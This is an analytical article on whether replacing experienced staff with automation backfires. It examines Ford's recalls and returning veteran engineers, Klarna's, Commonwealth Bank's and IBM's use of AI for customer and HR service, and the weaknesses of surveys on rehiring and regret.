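The brand ranking also counts annoyances as well as failures. Better cupholders were the largest contributor to the industry's improvement in 2026. JD Power gives separate awards to factories based only on defects and malfunctions, and all the winners it announced belonged to carmakers other than Ford. Few plants win, so this doesn't mean Ford's factories were bad, but it is a reason not to treat the brand ranking as a measure of operational failure.

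### Record recalls

Ford set a record for recalls in 2025, the year before it topped the survey. Carscoops counted 153 that year, covering 12.9 million vehicles. By 28 July 2026 Ford had issued another 61, covering 13.5 million vehicles, according to Carscoops' *Ford Hit 13.5 Million Recalls This Year* (2026). This was more than half of all vehicles recalled in the United States in that part of 2026.

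The two measures can move in opposite directions because they cover different cars. Recalls can come months or years after a sale, as Pickup Truck Talk's *Wait, What?* (2026) points out. Many of the 2025 recalls involved cars from the 2021 to 2024 model years, according to The Auto Wire's *Ford Sets New Recall Record in 2025* (2025), and Ford would have designed most of those cars before it added the veterans. Kumar Galhotra, Ford's chief operating officer, called recalls a "lagging indicator" and expected them to fall, but would not say when.

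The number of recalls also depends on how hard a company looks for faults. Accardi's *Ford Sets A Record For Most Recalls Ever Issued* reports that Ford attributes its 2025 record to more aggressive detection. ClubAlfa's *Ford claims 2025 was a "great year" despite over 100 recall campaigns* reports that a $165 million settlement with the US safety regulator required Ford to re-examine three years of recalls. Good veterans might even raise the number of recalls for a while by finding faults in cars that Ford had already sold.

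These explanations do not cover every recall. In July 2026 Ford recalled 79,579 Explorers and Aviators, all built since November 2025, because the driver's seat could recline by itself and trap someone behind it. A motor from a new supplier was misreading the seat's position. Ford had 133 reports and knew of no injuries. Ford had been adding veteran staff for more than two years when it adopted the motor, and a design review should look for new parts that don't work properly with existing software. However, this one miss does not show how many faults the reviews caught.

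A fairer test would compare model years at the same age, such as by counting repairs in the first two years of each. Ford could also compare vehicles that the veterans reviewed early in development with those that were too far along for early review. Published figures don't yet allow either comparison. In *Ford Earnings*, an analyst's note from October, Whiston (2026) judges that Ford is doing a good job on the warranty costs it can control. This is mildly encouraging, but it again reflects everything the company changed, not just the veterans' return.

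Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, has put the savings at "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars. Rosenholtz credits the engineers with these savings, but in the longer quotation that Rogelberg gives, Farley was talking about falling warranty and recall costs, whatever their cause.

Even so, the engineers may well be a good investment. If each costs $200,000 a year, all 350 cost $70 million. If total savings are $300 million a year, the engineers need to have caused only about a quarter of the savings to break even. That is plausible for people whose job is to find design faults early, although nobody outside Ford can check it.

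### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, announced in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents. It reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people. A year later, Klarna was recruiting people again, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that it had gone too far in using the chatbot to cut costs, according to the Associated Press story *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*, published by KSL. He told Bloomberg that the emphasis on cost had lowered quality.

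Both of Klarna's assessments could be right. Suppose the assistant is slightly better than people at the 90% of questions that are simple and much worse at the rest. Average satisfaction would then look fine, while customers with a disputed payment or a stolen identity got very poor service. Klarna has not published failure rates that would show whether this happened.

Klarna also kept its AI assistant, and later in 2025 it estimated that the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents. It recruited new staff so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna looked for them among students and people in rural areas who could work flexible hours from home, so it apparently didn't think the job needed experienced staff. The case supports keeping a human option for customers, but it is poor evidence for keeping the people who used to do the work.

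The reversal at Commonwealth Bank of Australia is better documented publicly, because a union took the bank to the national workplace tribunal. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. It said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and conceded that the jobs were not redundant. It let the staff choose between keeping their jobs, moving to another role or leaving.

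The bank decided to cut the staff before establishing that they had less work to do. It could have avoided this mistake by waiting a few months and counting the calls. The dispute was not about whether the AI system gave wrong answers or whether experienced staff gave better ones. It also received far more attention than its size would suggest, since it involved 45 people at a bank that employs tens of thousands.

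### IBM's human-resources assistant

IBM automated much of its human-resources work and has not reversed the decision. Its assistant, AskHR, answers employees' questions and handles routine tasks such as employment verification letters. IBM reports that AskHR handles 94% of common questions, and people handle the rest. In 2025 the chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said AI had replaced the work of a few hundred human-resources staff. He added that IBM's total employment had grown because it had hired more programmers and salespeople.

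Much of this work leaves room for error. If AskHR gives an employee the wrong number of holiday days, somebody can usually correct it later without much trouble. A bank that wrongly refuses a payment or a carmaker that installs a dangerous part has less room for error. IBM also automated only part of the service and kept people to answer the questions that AskHR cannot. Those people need to know the rules well, since the cases that reach them are presumably the complicated ones.

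IBM's reported success, though, is no stronger as evidence than Klarna's reported regret. The figures are IBM's own, and the company has a reason to describe its experience favourably because it sells similar AI products to other firms. The 94% could also include questions that AskHR closed because an employee gave up or believed a wrong answer.

### Surveys of rehiring and regret

Surveys might avoid relying on a few famous companies. SHL, which sells tests for assessing staff, asked workers whether an employer had replaced them and then wanted them back. The recruitment firm Robert Half asked hiring managers, and Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, asked executives. Gartner, a business research firm, asked heads of customer service whether they had cut staff at all.

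| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| SHL, 2026 | 2,036 employed adults | 19% in the US and 13% in the UK said AI had cost them their job and the same employer had then asked them back |
| Robert Half, 2026 | 2,000 hiring managers | 29% said their company had hired again for roles it had eliminated |
| Orgvue, 2025 | More than 1,000 senior executives | 39% had made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of those admitted wrong decisions about it |
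| Gartner, 2025 | 321 customer-service leaders | 20% had cut staff because of AI |

The SHL result cannot be right for the whole country. About 160 million people work in the United States, so 19% would mean about 30 million people asked back. That is dozens of times the number of layoffs that people have blamed on generative AI over a year, which TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) puts in the hundreds of thousands.

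The survey's wording may explain part of the gap. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), the answer covered people who had been "laid off or replaced by AI" and then asked back. People laid off for another reason might say yes, and so might people who lost one task to a chatbot and later resumed it. People who take online surveys for a reward also sometimes click without reading. *AI Rebounding* cautions that respondents may not know why their jobs ended, and that being asked back does not mean they were rehired.

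SHL also surveyed only people who currently had jobs, so it missed those who had lost their job to AI and were still looking for work. Their employers were the least likely to have changed their minds. The result was highest, at 24%, among workers aged 18 to 24, who are too young to have the long experience that is supposed to be irreplaceable.

Robert Half's question is closer to the decision that firms face, but a company that refills a role has not necessarily rehired the person who used to do it. According to KSL, the managers reported hiring for "the same or similar roles". The new person might be a cheaper beginner or work in another country, so refilling the role may not restore the lost experience. The managers' reasons are more relevant. About 40% said AI could not replace institutional knowledge, and 38% said they had underestimated the need for human quality control. These are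 opinions about why a cut went wrong, and Robert Half, which collected them, earns money when companies recruit.

Orgvue's finding is even harder to interpret. An executive who admits to wrong decisions about redundancies may mean that the company cut too many people, chose the wrong ones, handled the process badly or cut too few in another department. Since 39% of the executives had made AI redundancies and 55% of those had regrets, about 21% of all the executives had made such cuts and regretted something about them, though headlines tend to use the 55%. Orgvue also sells workforce-planning software, so it benefits if executives believe that they plan badly.

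Forecasts are often reported alongside these surveys as if they were results. TechSpot's article cites figures of about half from Gartner and the research firm Forrester. These are predictions, but the article's subheading presents them as studies finding that as many as half of the firms that replaced staff with AI regret it or are hiring again. Gartner's survey found that only a fifth of customer-service leaders, about 64 of 321, had cut staff at all, so few had cuts to reverse.

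Employment records are a better guide than people's memories. Visier analyzed records of 2.4 million workers at 142 companies and found that about 5% of laid-off workers returned to the same employer. TechSpot reports that the analysis also showed rehiring had been rising. The 5% figure covers layoffs for every reason, so it may understate how often companies reverse AI cuts. It also counts only people who came back, whereas Robert Half counted refilled roles, whoever filled them.

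### Why regret does not measure failure

A firm may rehire staff even if its failures haven't increased, because its business has grown, its remaining staff are exhausted, or its customers dislike talking to software. A firm whose failures doubled may never rehire anyone, because the extra failures cost it less than the wages it saves. This is most likely where customers bear the harm. The rehiring rate could therefore be higher in an industry where automation works well than in one where it is hurting people.

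News coverage is also biased toward cuts that went badly, because an uneventful layoff rarely makes a good story a year later. Suppose 1,000 firms cut experienced staff and the cuts go badly at 100 of them. If journalists report 20 of the bad cases and only 9 of the 900 uneventful ones, about 70% of the stories will be about cuts that went badly, although only 10% of the cuts did.

Companies also have reasons to hide their mistakes. Lucy Beaumont of SHL told the Associated Press that firms whose shareholders liked the original cuts may reverse them quietly. Other firms may not know they made a mistake, like the phone manufacturer that had not noticed the link between worker turnover and later failures. These cases would make mistaken cuts look rarer than they are, and nobody knows whether this effect is larger than that of journalists' preference for stories about reversals.

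A more useful survey would collect the number of outages, complaints or returned products at each firm in the year before the cuts and in each of the three years after. It would also collect the same figures from similar firms that automated but kept their experienced staff. Firms might refuse to answer, but proper records from even a few dozen would be better evidence than another thousand opinions on whether the cuts were wise.
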